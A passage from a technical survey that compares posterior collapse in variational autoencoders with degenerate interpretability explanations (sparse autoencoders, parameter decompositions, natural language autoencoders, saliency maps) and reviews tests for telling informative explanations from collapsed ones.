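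A latent whose mean is 0.6 or −0.6, depending on the input, and whose standard deviation is 0.8 has a rate of 0.22 nats. At a mean of 0.6, the ordinary penalty has a gradient of 0.6 with respect to the mean and $0.8-1/0.8=-0.45$ with respect to the standard deviation. Reducing the penalty therefore shrinks the mean and adds noise. With a floor of 0.5 nats, the penalty is $\max(0.5,\,0.22)=0.5$ and doesn't change when the encoder changes slightly. Both gradients are then zero, so only reconstruction affects the latent. If the means grow to 1 and −1 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the rate is 0.82 and the full penalty gradient returns.

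The paper tried floors from 0 to 8 nats on CIFAR-10 and found that values between 0.125 and 2 improved the score. Chen and colleagues point out that the penalty switches on abruptly at the floor. Their softer version keeps an ordinary rate penalty but adjusts its weight slowly, lowering it when the rate is below the target and raising it when the rate is well above.

A latent can also meet the floor without carrying information. For example, if the encoder gives every input a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the rate is exactly 0.5 nats. The table shows a partial version of this problem. With free bits for each latent, a rate of 2.96 nats lowered the reconstruction loss by only 1.33 compared with ordinary training. With one floor for the whole code, nearly the same rate lowered it by 2.75. The model with one floor had only three active latents, while the other had 32, so choosing the model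 with more active latents would have meant choosing the less useful one.

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) rejects free bits for its own models, which predict a representation of one part of the data from another. It argues that free bits suit a standard VAE because the decoder is the only path from the code to the output, so forcing latents to be active "necessarily improves reconstruction". The example with a constant mean shows that forcing latents to be active doesn't necessarily improve reconstruction, even in a standard VAE.

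Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs*, leave the objective alone and restrict the encoder so that it can't match the prior. The simplest way is to fix its variance at a different value. If the prior's variance is 1 and the encoder's is always 0.25, the rate can't fall below

$$\tfrac12(0.25-1-\ln 0.25)\approx0.32\text{ nats}$$

An empty code now has a rate of 0.32 nats but carries no information. If the means are normally distributed across inputs with variance 0.75, the rate is 0.69 nats and the code carries 0.69 nats of information. When the decoder uses all of that information, the improvement in reconstruction offsets the rate, so the informative code has a lower total loss than the empty one instead of tying with it.

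Their main version uses a sequence of codes, for example one for each row of an image. The prior assumes that neighbouring codes have a correlation of $\alpha$, but the encoder adds independent noise to each. For one latent repeated over $n$ positions, this guarantees a rate of at least

$$\delta=\tfrac12\big[(n-2)\ln(1+\alpha^2)-\ln(1-\alpha^2)\big]$$

With 32 positions and $\alpha=0.5$, the minimum is about 3.5 nats. On CIFAR-10, the model used about 31 bits of code per image and scored 2.83 bits per dimension, the same as its decoder without latents.

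The drawback is that the codes no longer fill the space the prior covers, so the decoder may receive codes unlike those it was trained on when it generates new images. Razavi and colleagues train a second prior to match the codes the encoder produces. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) normalizes the encoder's outputs instead and reports better results than either free bits or δ-VAEs.

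A TopK SAE resembles these methods in that it doesn't penalize the size of the latents it keeps. But $k$ is the maximum number of active latents, and a trained SAE normally uses all $k$ whether or not an input needs that many. The dense latents that Gao and colleagues found at $k=512$ seem to result from setting $k$ too high. BatchTopK's more flexible limit is closer to a δ-VAE, which can encode more than its minimum amount of information for complicated images.

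The auxiliary loss for dead latents has the same purpose as free bits but works differently. Free bits only remove a pressure towards the prior, and removing that pressure wouldn't revive a dead SAE latent. The auxiliary loss gives the dead latent a gradient from the reconstruction error. Because this error varies from input to input, a constant output can't reproduce it, so the auxiliary loss is harder to satisfy with uninformative activations than a minimum rate is.

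### Training the encoder first

He et al. train the encoder before each decoder update until the bound stops improving, which usually takes 30 to 100 encoder updates. They return to ordinary training once the mutual information between input and code stops rising. On Yelp reviews, 10 encoder updates per decoder update gave a rate of 1.1 nats, compared with 3.6 for 30 updates and 4.2 for 50. Overall, training took two to four times as long as for an ordinary VAE.

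This remedy helps only if a slow encoder is the problem. When Song and colleagues tried it on Fashion-MNIST, the share of active latents rose only from 13 to 16 per cent. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the share stayed at 6 per cent.

It probably wouldn't free an interlocked selector and predictor either. If the predictor has specialized in the worse sentence, that sentence is the selector's best choice, and more selector updates reinforce that choice. In a VAE, by contrast, once the decoder starts to use the code, the encoder's best response is to put information in it.

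Pretraining gives the encoder a larger head start. Li and colleagues first trained an ordinary autoencoder with no rate penalty, then kept its encoder and restarted training with a random decoder. Under the usual objective, the code collapsed immediately. Annealing preserved about 1 nat, and annealing with free bits preserved 3.85. A simple classifier trained on codes from all three techniques combined, using 100 labelled Yelp reviews, identified the sentiment correctly 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent for codes from an ordinary VAE and 78.4 per cent for codes from an autoencoder.

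The supervised warm start of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also trains the encoder, in this case the verbalizer, to produce sensible output before the main training begins. The NLA's KL penalty then preserves the effects of the warm start, including any mistakes, because it pulls the verbalizer towards its own warm-started version. In a VAE, the KL penalty erases what the encoder learned in pretraining, because it pulls the code towards a prior that is the same for every input.

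Pretraining therefore serves a different purpose in each method. It moves a VAE away from the empty code, but another measure is needed to keep it away. In an NLA, pretraining determines which convention the model adopts among those that reconstruct about equally well. The NLA with the implausible warm start kept most of its reconstruction score, so pretraining can establish a false vocabulary as effectively as a true one.

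### Weaker decoders and shorter paths

A text decoder that can see all the previous words may not need the code. Word dropout hides some of them. During training, Bowman and colleagues kept each previous word with probability $k$ and otherwise replaced it with a marker for an unknown word, so the decoder learned

$$p\big(x_i\mid \text{masked }x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,z\big)$$

Word dropout and annealing kept the rate at 2 nats in the test described earlier. In later experiments on a large collection of books, word dropout hid 75 per cent of the words. Ordinary dropout, which removes random parts of each word's vector, didn't help.

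Their VAE used its code most when the decoder saw no previous words, but it then predicted the text much less well.

Skip connections make the code easier to use without hiding anything. In an ordinary decoder, the code enters at the first layer and later layers may lose it. *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse With Generative Skip Models* (2018) feeds it into every layer:

$$h_\ell=f_\ell(h_{\ell-1},\,z)$$

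The paper proves that this family of models has higher mutual information between data and code. In the experiments in *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021), skip connections raised the rate, the mutual information and the number of active latents, while the bound stayed about the same. The ordinary VAE also deteriorated faster as the decoder became more powerful. The skip version had more parameters. Skip connections also reduced collapse without ruling it out, since a decoder can still learn to ignore them. But the similar bounds suggest that architecture can determine which solution training reaches when the alternatives have nearly equal bounds.

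VPD's rank-one limit also restricts the architecture, but it prevents a different failure than word dropout does. Word dropout removes the decoder's other source of information, so an empty code makes reconstruction worse. The rank-one limit makes each subcomponent too small to contain the whole network, which rules out the simplest version of the relabelled model. It is also less restrictive than word dropout, because a sum of enough rank-one matrices can rebuild any weight matrix exactly.

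Requiring alignment maps in causal abstraction to be linear is a closer match for weakening the decoder. A powerful map can carry out the algorithm by itself, just as a powerful decoder can write the text. The linear requirement also has a similar drawback, since a simple map may miss a variable that the network uses.

An NLA has no obvious use for word dropout. Its reconstructor reads only the explanation, so an empty explanation already scores badly.

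### Discrete codes

A vector-quantized VAE (VQ-VAE) replaces the continuous code with an entry from a learned list, the codebook. The encoder outputs a vector $e(x)$, and the decoder receives the closest of $K$ codebook vectors:

$$k(x)=\arg\min_j\|e(x)-c_j\|^2$$

As Razavi and colleagues note, if the prior gives all $K$ entries equal probability, the KL divergence is $\ln K$ for every input, or 6.24 nats with 512 entries. Because this penalty is constant, it can't push the encoder towards an empty code. *Improve Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation with Discrete Latent Bottleneck* (2020) uses a discrete code for text, with the aim of keeping it informative without harming the language model.

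Discrete codes can fail through codebook collapse, in which the encoder uses only a few entries. An entry that is never the closest to any input receives no training signal from the reconstruction, so it tends to stay unused. If only eight of the 512 entries are in use, the code carries at most $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, and if only one is in use, it carries no information. The KL divergence is 6.24 nats in both cases, so the usual measure of collapse does not detect the problem. Counting how often the encoder chooses each entry does.

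Dead SAE latents are a very close counterpart to unused codebook entries, and resetting works for both. Practitioners often reset unused entries to recent encoder outputs, much as Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents.

A codebook that uses every entry avoids codebook collapse but can still be uninformative about structure. For example, an SAE with $k=1$ is almost a codebook, except that it can also scale the chosen entry, and with enough entries it becomes the lookup table that Gao and colleagues describe.

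### Decoders that must respond to the code

Wang and colleagues traced collapse to latents that don't affect the likelihood. Their remedy is an identifiable decoder, whose architecture guarantees that different codes produce different distributions. They build it from the gradient of a convex function, which maps different codes to different outputs if the function is strictly convex. A later variant also requires outputs to differ by at least a set multiple of the distance between the codes.

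Song and colleagues compared both with an ordinary VAE. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of active latents rose from 13 per cent to 42 per cent for the basic version and up to 80 per cent for the stricter one. The rate rose from 7.1 nats to 25.2 and 49.5 respectively, and on CelebA, a set of face photographs, it rose from 40.9 nats to more than 300. Some of the generated digits contained artefacts. The restriction on architecture may be part of the reason, although these models also had about three times as many parameters in some tests.

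Song and colleagues' own remedy, published in 2025, works with any architecture. Their latent-reconstruction loss starts with a code $z$ drawn from the prior, decodes it, and checks whether the encoder can recover it:

$$\|\mu(D(z))-z\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the decoder and $\mu$ is the mean the encoder outputs. If the decoder ignores the code, the encoder's best output is zero, which gives an expected loss of 1 per latent. The weight on this loss has to rise gradually, because a model can learn to recover codes without learning to represent the data.

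On Omniglot, the new loss raised the share of active latents from 6 to 86 per cent, while the rate rose only from 2.3 to 7.8 nats. On CelebA, every latent became active at a rate of 63.9 nats. Results were weaker on MNIST, where a moderate weight raised the share only from 16 to 22 per cent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even a high weight may enforce the constraint weakly, and that the two reconstruction losses can be hard to minimize together.

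An NLA could use a similar check, in which the reconstructor turns an explanation into an activation and the verbalizer then describes that activation. This would penalize a reconstructor that ignores details in the text. It wouldn't expose the swap of "dog" and "cat", because the reconstructor would turn "cat" into the dog activation and the verbalizer would describe that activation as "cat", so the text would come back unchanged.

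### Less noise for the same charge

Demisse's 2026 method, λ-VAE, changes how a VAE samples its code. The encoder still outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each latent, but the decoder receives

$$z=\mu+s^{\lambda}\varepsilon,\qquad \lambda\ge1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The rate penalty still uses the original $s$. Since $s$ is normally below 1, raising it to a power reduces the noise, which gives the decoder more reason to use the latent. Demisse calls the method variance equalization because, at a given $\lambda$, the change pushes every latent towards the same standard deviation. For $\lambda=2$, that value is 0.5.

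A formula sets $\lambda$ separately for each latent:

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(1,\;\frac{\ln(1-1/\delta)}{2\ln s}\right)$$

Substituting this into $s^\lambda$ shows that the rule simply caps the noise at $\sqrt{1-1/\delta}$. The cap is 0.40 for $\delta=1.19$ and 0.10 for $\delta=1.01$.

With the stronger setting, the number of active latents rose from 14 to 29 of 30 on MNIST and from 17 to 30 on Omniglot. In the model with a pixel-by-pixel decoder, ordinary training left 378 of 512 latents collapsed, and the new method left none. But samples from the prior got worse on Omniglot, because the codes no longer matched the prior. The weaker setting produced better samples than the ordinary VAE and still had 29 active latents.

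The reported losses need more caution because the method's penalty understates the information in the code that the decoder receives. For a latent with a mean of 0 and $s=0.5$, under a noise cap of 0.10, the penalty is 0.32 nats, while the code's true rate is 1.81 nats. With a penalty this low, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood, so part of the drop in loss on MNIST, from 97.2 to 78.4 nats, may come from the understated penalty.

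SAE researchers treat a similar trick, shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions to lower the L1 penalty, as a loophole to close.

### Variational sparse autoencoders

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined the two kinds of model by adding a VAE's random sampling and KL penalty to a TopK SAE trained on a small Pythia model. The noise was meant to push the latents apart and give each a clearer role. The variational version did worse on the main measures, although it did better on some tests of feature independence. It also had many more dead latents, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty, so adding the VAE's objective seems to have caused posterior collapse in the SAE as well.

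SAEs and VAEs conflict in how they handle a latent that isn't useful for a given input. An SAE sets the latent to zero, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction, whereas a VAE's encoder outputs the prior, so the decoder receives noise at full strength. In a VAE, a latent for words starting with S might be useful on 5 per cent of tokens and add noise on the other 95 per cent. A simple linear decoder can avoid that noise only by ignoring the latent on every token.

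*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) analyses weaknesses in both sparse and variational autoencoders and proposes a hybrid. On images and language-model activations, the hybrid produced sparser codes without worse reconstruction. The paper also proves that the hybrid's best-scoring solutions recover certain kinds of low-dimensional structure in the data, but this doesn't establish that the network being studied uses the same structure.

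### Information that the reader can't use

A collapsed VAE code contains too little information, whereas a private code contains plenty in a form that an outside reader can't understand. The comma and full stop carry 0.69 nats about a review's sentiment, the maximum for two equally common labels, so a free-bits floor of 0.5 would have no effect. The predictor already depends on the selected mark, so weakening the predictor or updating the selector more often wouldn't help either.

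Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A disentangled code gives each underlying factor, such as size or colour, its own latent. If a model has at least two latents and they are independent under the prior, infinitely many one-to-one transformations of such a code make every new latent depend on all the old ones without changing the overall distribution of codes. A decoder that reverses the transformation produces exactly the same data.

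Suppose $z_1$ represents an object's size and $z_2$ its colour, and both are standard normal under the prior. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new latents are also independent and standard normal, but each one mixes size with colour. If the encoder's variance is 0.25 for both latents, an object with means $(1,1)$ has a rate of 1.64 nats. After the rotation, its means are $(1.41,0)$ and its rate is still 1.64. The two codes have the same rate, mutual information and reconstruction, so a remedy that only raises the rate can't favour the first over the second.

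An actual VAE may be less free to rotate its code. If size needs less noise than colour, the rotated code needs correlated noise, which the usual encoder can't produce. The training bound then favours some axes over others based on how precisely each direction must be encoded, and these axes need not match what people mean by size and colour. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

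An adversary doesn't necessarily resolve this. *Improve Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation with Discrete Latent Bottleneck* notes that some VAEs replace the KL penalty with an adversarial one, which trains a classifier to distinguish the encoder's codes from samples of the prior. This no longer penalizes the encoder for giving different inputs different codes, so it can help against collapse. But the rotated codes have the same distribution as the original ones, so the classifier can't distinguish between them.

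Interpretability methods can add assumptions, such as sparsity, to distinguish between otherwise equally good solutions. If only one of two features is present at a time, the original code might be $(1,0)$, with an L1 penalty of 1. Rotating it gives $(0.71,0.71)$, with a penalty of 1.41, so an SAE would favor the original. However, the sparsest code can still be wrong, as happens in feature absorption.

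Interpretability researchers can also compare the code with an existing trained network, which most VAE researchers cannot do. A VAE's latents have no meaning beyond their role in the model that was trained with them. Researchers can test a claim about a language model's weights or activations by changing those weights or activations and measuring what happens.

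## Tests that separate informative decompositions from collapsed ones

Most of the degenerate explanations described so far did well on at least one score, so a single good score is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Researchers can choose from about ten kinds of test, ranging from checks that take seconds to experiments that involve training many explainers or building a network whose mechanisms are known in advance.

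### Counting parts and measuring information

The quickest test is to count how many latents or subcomponents are ever used, and how many are active on a typical input. In a VAE, a count of zero means the code is empty. In VPD, a very high count per token shows that the decomposition is approaching the relabelled model, which happens when the importance penalty is too weak.

The result depends on which subcomponents count as used. Bushnaq and colleagues found that many subcomponents have tiny, meaningless importances, so they recommend plotting the logarithm of each subcomponent's average importance. The plot usually drops sharply between live and dead subcomponents. In their model, the number of live subcomponents ranged from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first.

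A good count doesn't show that the parts are real, since a lookup table can also have a very low count per input.

Information measures, such as the rate of a VAE, can show that a code is nearly empty even when its latents count as active. Neither these measures nor reconstruction scores can detect a private code, because such a code may carry all the information the reader needs.

### Saliency maps from random networks

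Another test that takes little compute is to apply the explanation method to a network with random weights. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this test well known. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For the function $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map.

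"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, progressively from the output back towards the input, and compares the saliency maps at each stage. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The gradient and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps barely changed when every weight was randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

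With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the values had changed, so the correlation with the original map was about zero unless the comparison ignored sign. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

### Disputes about the saliency tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A trained network and a random one might both respond to it, so similar maps could both be right.

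They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, a network had to recognize which digits were missing their bottom half. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks and highlighted the relevant photograph, so it does depend on the model, at least on some tasks. But the gradient also passed, so the revised test gives no reason to prefer either method.

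Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that passing can also mean little. Researchers often compare two maps $A$ and $B$ using the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero. With variances of 1 and $C=0.01$, the factor is about 0.005, and a low similarity counts as a pass. Pure noise would therefore do extremely well. Repeating the method on the same network would expose noise that changes every time, but gradients can look like noise and still be the same on every run.

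Their other objection is that randomizing only the later layers should leave a faithful map partly unchanged. If the early layers filter out the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, so the map should still mark the lake as unimportant. This objection is weaker when every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed in that case either.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation beat several gradient methods when they blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output. They conclude that randomization tests shouldn't be used to rank methods, which seems right. The tests are still useful as a warning, provided the correct explanation should have changed.

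### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

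Correcting for multiple comparisons would have fixed the salmon study. In interpretability, a harder problem is that a score may be far above guessing but no better than the score from a random network. The paper therefore applies the same method to $B$ random networks and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks scoring at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If three of 20 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p=4/21$, or about 0.19. If none do, $p=1/21$, or about 0.048, so 20 random networks are just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

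The paper used 100 random networks in each of three experiments with linear probes:

| Information probed | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer clearly better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Large advantage | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Locations of places, in Pythia-160M | Large advantage | Final layers significantly better |

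The test measures what training added, so these results don't mean that most of BERT's layers lack information about sentiment or grammar. The words themselves contain a lot of it, and even random layers preserve much of what they receive.

In the experiment on locations, the random networks kept Pythia's trained word embeddings. A probe on these embeddings alone could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Anyone who compared the probe's results with guessing would have credited the later layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

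The test therefore measures different things depending on which random network is used. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest tests what the later layers contribute. Neither test shows that an explanation is true, since a false explanation may still fit a trained network better than a random one.

### Random explainers

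Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the explainer, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their frozen SAEs. If the score hardly falls, the score can't show that the randomized part had learned anything useful, although the fully trained explainer may still be correct.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from the observation that the loss of ordinary SAEs levels off early in training, while the decoder directions are still close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that small adjustments to random directions may account for most of the improvement in reconstruction.

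Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary won't necessarily catch errors that come from learning. An SAE with feature absorption, for example, may easily beat the random dictionary because it has learned real features, even though some of its labels are wrong.

### Fresh readers and mismatched explanations

Evaluating an explanation with a separately trained model, such as EVAL-X for selected inputs or an independently trained reconstructor for an NLA, tests for codes that only the model trained with the explainer can decode. It doesn't catch an explanation that copies the source text, because a separately trained model can use that text too.

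A related test gives the reader an explanation that belongs to a different input. If the reader does just as well, the explanation's specific content wasn't helping. Lek and colleagues measure the difference as

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid \text{matched explanation})}{p(y\mid \text{mismatched explanation})}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to a question about the source text. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 with the matched explanation and 0.2 with the mismatched one, the score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. If both explanations say only that someone lent a book, the score on who lent it is zero. The test therefore catches empty and vague explanations.

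The score also depends on the reader. If an NLA had swapped "dog" and "cat", the score would be negative for a reader who takes the words literally but positive for one trained with the verbalizer.

Even with a fresh reader, a high score doesn't mean the details are true. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation called him Kristopher Ellis and suggested the surnames Gellell and Ellzell. These names are wrong, but two resemble "Grizzell", so they could still help a reader match the explanation to the text.

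### Ablation error at different attack strengths

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the error under a freshly started attack the most important measure of a VPD decomposition. Testing at one attack strength isn't enough, because their decomposition was fairly robust to 20-step attacks but failed badly under longer ones.

The recommended step size is smaller for longer attacks, so that the number of steps times the step size stays at about 2. Attacks on different decompositions should use the same settings and the same number of texts, because sharing masks across more texts weakens the adversary.

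A curve of error against attack strength is easier to interpret next to the same curve for a decomposition trained without an adversary. It also needs to be reported with the number of important subcomponents, because the relabelled model has no error at any attack strength. The attack tests only whether parts are necessary, so it can't detect when a real part has the wrong label.

### Agreement between training runs

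If a method finds the network's real parts, we might expect it to find the same ones when trained again from a different random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by matching each part from one run with the most similar part from another and averaging the cosine similarities. They compared the columns and rows of VPD subcomponents both separately and together, and ran the same test on transcoders.

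| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD columns | 0.48 |
| VPD rows | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |

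The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their columns times the cosine between their rows, and $0.48\times0.52$ is about 0.25. VPD's agreement is far above chance, but two runs don't find the same set of parts. Transcoders trained on activations agreed much more than those trained on final predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much disagreement between runs matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they value faithfulness more than agreement. If they are right, a researcher shouldn't describe the results of one run as *the* mechanisms of the network. Claims that hold in every run, such as the effect of removing a certain ability, would be safer.

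SAEs have a similar problem in that they are very sensitive to hyperparameters and initialization, according to Paulo and Belrose (2025) and other work cited by Korznikov and colleagues. If decoder directions stay close to their random initial values, runs with different initializations can't produce closely matching directions.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct either. The VAE that Alemi and colleagues restarted dozens of times collapsed to an empty code every time. The relabelled model would also match perfectly between runs, because the whole network is the same each time.

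### Two correct circuits

Runs can also disagree because the test allows more than one right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

Suppose we test a circuit by setting every node outside it to zero. The circuit containing only $A$, the one containing only $B$, and the one containing both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring small circuits rules out the last but gives no reason to choose $A$ over $B$. One run might return $A$ and another $B$, and both results would pass the test.

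The paper resolves this by adding a test that sets one node to a chosen value. If $A$ is set to 1 when $X=0$, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. Likewise, the circuit containing only $A$ fails when $B$ is set to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test.

An adversary that can only ablate nodes wouldn't find this problem. If $A$ stays intact, scaling $B$ anywhere between zero and its normal value never changes the output, so the circuit containing only $A$ survives every attack. The adversary can't set $B$ to 1 when its normal value is 0, because that isn't an ablation.

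Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests would leave just one. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until researchers can distinguish between them.

### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they build the data or the network themselves. For example, when every feature in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but its dictionary contained close matches for only three of the 3,200 known features.

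Testing a method on a network with known mechanisms can also show whether it wrongly combines separate parts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups of eight, and the circuits within each group can be added together without exceeding rank one. Without its frequency penalty, VPD could therefore report eight parts instead of 64. InterpBench provides transformers trained to contain known circuits, so that circuit discovery methods can be tested in the same way.

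The main weakness of artificial cases is that they may be easier than real ones, or different in ways that matter. Size alone can change the result, as a rough calculation for the soft-frozen SAE shows. Its decoder may move each direction only until the cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8. The synthetic activations had 100 dimensions, and among 3,200 random directions in that space, the closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Moving that direction as far as allowed could raise the cosine to about 0.84, which would count as a close match. With 73,728 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same process could reach only about 0.67. A largely random dictionary might therefore pass the small benchmark but not a larger one.

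### Gain over a baseline

The most practical test is whether an explanation helps someone do a task better than they could without it. The result depends on the baseline, and the obvious baseline for an NLA is the text that produced the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a limit on what an NLA can add. The activation is computed from the conversation, and the explanation is written from the activation. Each step can lose information about what was said but can't add any:

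$$I(\text{truth};\text{explanation})\le I(\text{truth};\text{activation})\le I(\text{truth};\text{conversation})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and the truth is any fact that the conversation determines. An ideal reader of the conversation therefore can't learn anything more about such facts from an explanation, although a real reader might find the explanation easier to use. The more important test is whether explanations reveal facts about the model's processing, such as whether a hint changed its answer.

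Other tools provide a second baseline. In the test with close rivals, an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a language model a gain of 19 per cent. The logit lens, which lists the words the model would predict if an activation were its final one, gave at most 7 per cent. The NLAs gave gains of 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma, so they were more useful than the logit lens but not clearly better than the oracle.

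Lek and colleagues point to another test, CHIVE, which measures whether tools such as NLAs help predict how a model would behave in a different situation more than reading the original text does. Tests of usefulness also need random baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that without them, these tests can produce the same false positives as any other score.

### Which tests have caught which failures

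The table lists measured cases only. "Caught" means that the test exposed the failure, and "missed" means that the explanation still scored well.

| Test | Empty code | Relabelled model | Lookup table | Private code | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of used parts | Caught: collapsed VAEs | Caught in part: VPD with a weak penalty | Caught in part: transcoders that split features | Untested | Missed: frozen SAEs |
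| Information and reconstruction | Caught: collapsed VAEs | Untested | Untested | Missed: implausible NLA | Missed: SAEs on random networks |
| Random model | Untested | Untested | Caught: non-linear alignment maps | Untested | Caught: Guided Backpropagation on ordinary images |
| Random explainer | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught: SAE scores that frozen SAEs can match |
| Fresh reader | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught: L2X; missed: some ten-word codes | Untested |
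| Mismatched explanation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Worst-case ablation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught: six-part graph |
| Agreement between runs | Missed: collapsed VAEs | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Planted mechanisms | Caught: VAE on data with a known best rate | Untested | Caught: non-linear alignment maps | Caught: small NLAs on synthetic text | Caught: SAEs that missed most features |
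| Gain over a baseline | Caught: text VAEs | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught: SAE edits barely better than no edit |

We can fill in some of the untested entries by reasoning alone. The relabelled model reproduces both random and trained networks perfectly, so the significance test would give it a $p$-value of 1. A lookup table that has memorized the test inputs would get the same result.

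The row for mismatched explanations is empty because Lek and colleagues used the test to follow NLAs during training, not to examine explanations already known to be degenerate. A simple trial would apply the test to an NLA with a deliberately swapped vocabulary, using both a co-trained reader and a fresh one.

### Three known cases

The six-part graph for "her" passes a count of parts and a test with random masks, but fails the adversarial test. Checking for overconfidence takes less compute but doesn't distinguish it from the 150-part graph, which is also overconfident. Agreement between runs might even be misleading, because the six subcomponents are real and important, so repeated searches could keep finding them while leaving out the same competing pathways.

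The most useful test for the frozen-component SAE is to compare it with a fully trained SAE on several measures, since no frozen version matches the trained one on all of them. Causal editing or automated interpretability alone would not distinguish the soft-frozen decoder from a trained one. Randomizing the language model wouldn't help, because the problem is in the dictionary.

Comparing runs could help with the soft-frozen SAE, although this is untested. If two runs with different starting points both moved a direction as far as possible towards the same feature, the two directions would have a cosine of only about 0.45. That would be informative if fully trained SAEs agreed much more closely across runs, but they might not, because they are also sensitive to initialization.

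The implausible NLA passes the reconstruction test. Comparing runs that differ only in random seed would probably miss the problem too, because both runs would begin with the same implausible warm start. Researchers saw the problem when they changed the warm start and had a judge rate the claims.

A test with mismatched explanations would need a fresh reader who interprets the words by their ordinary meaning. Checking claims against the source text is more direct, but it works only for claims about the text.
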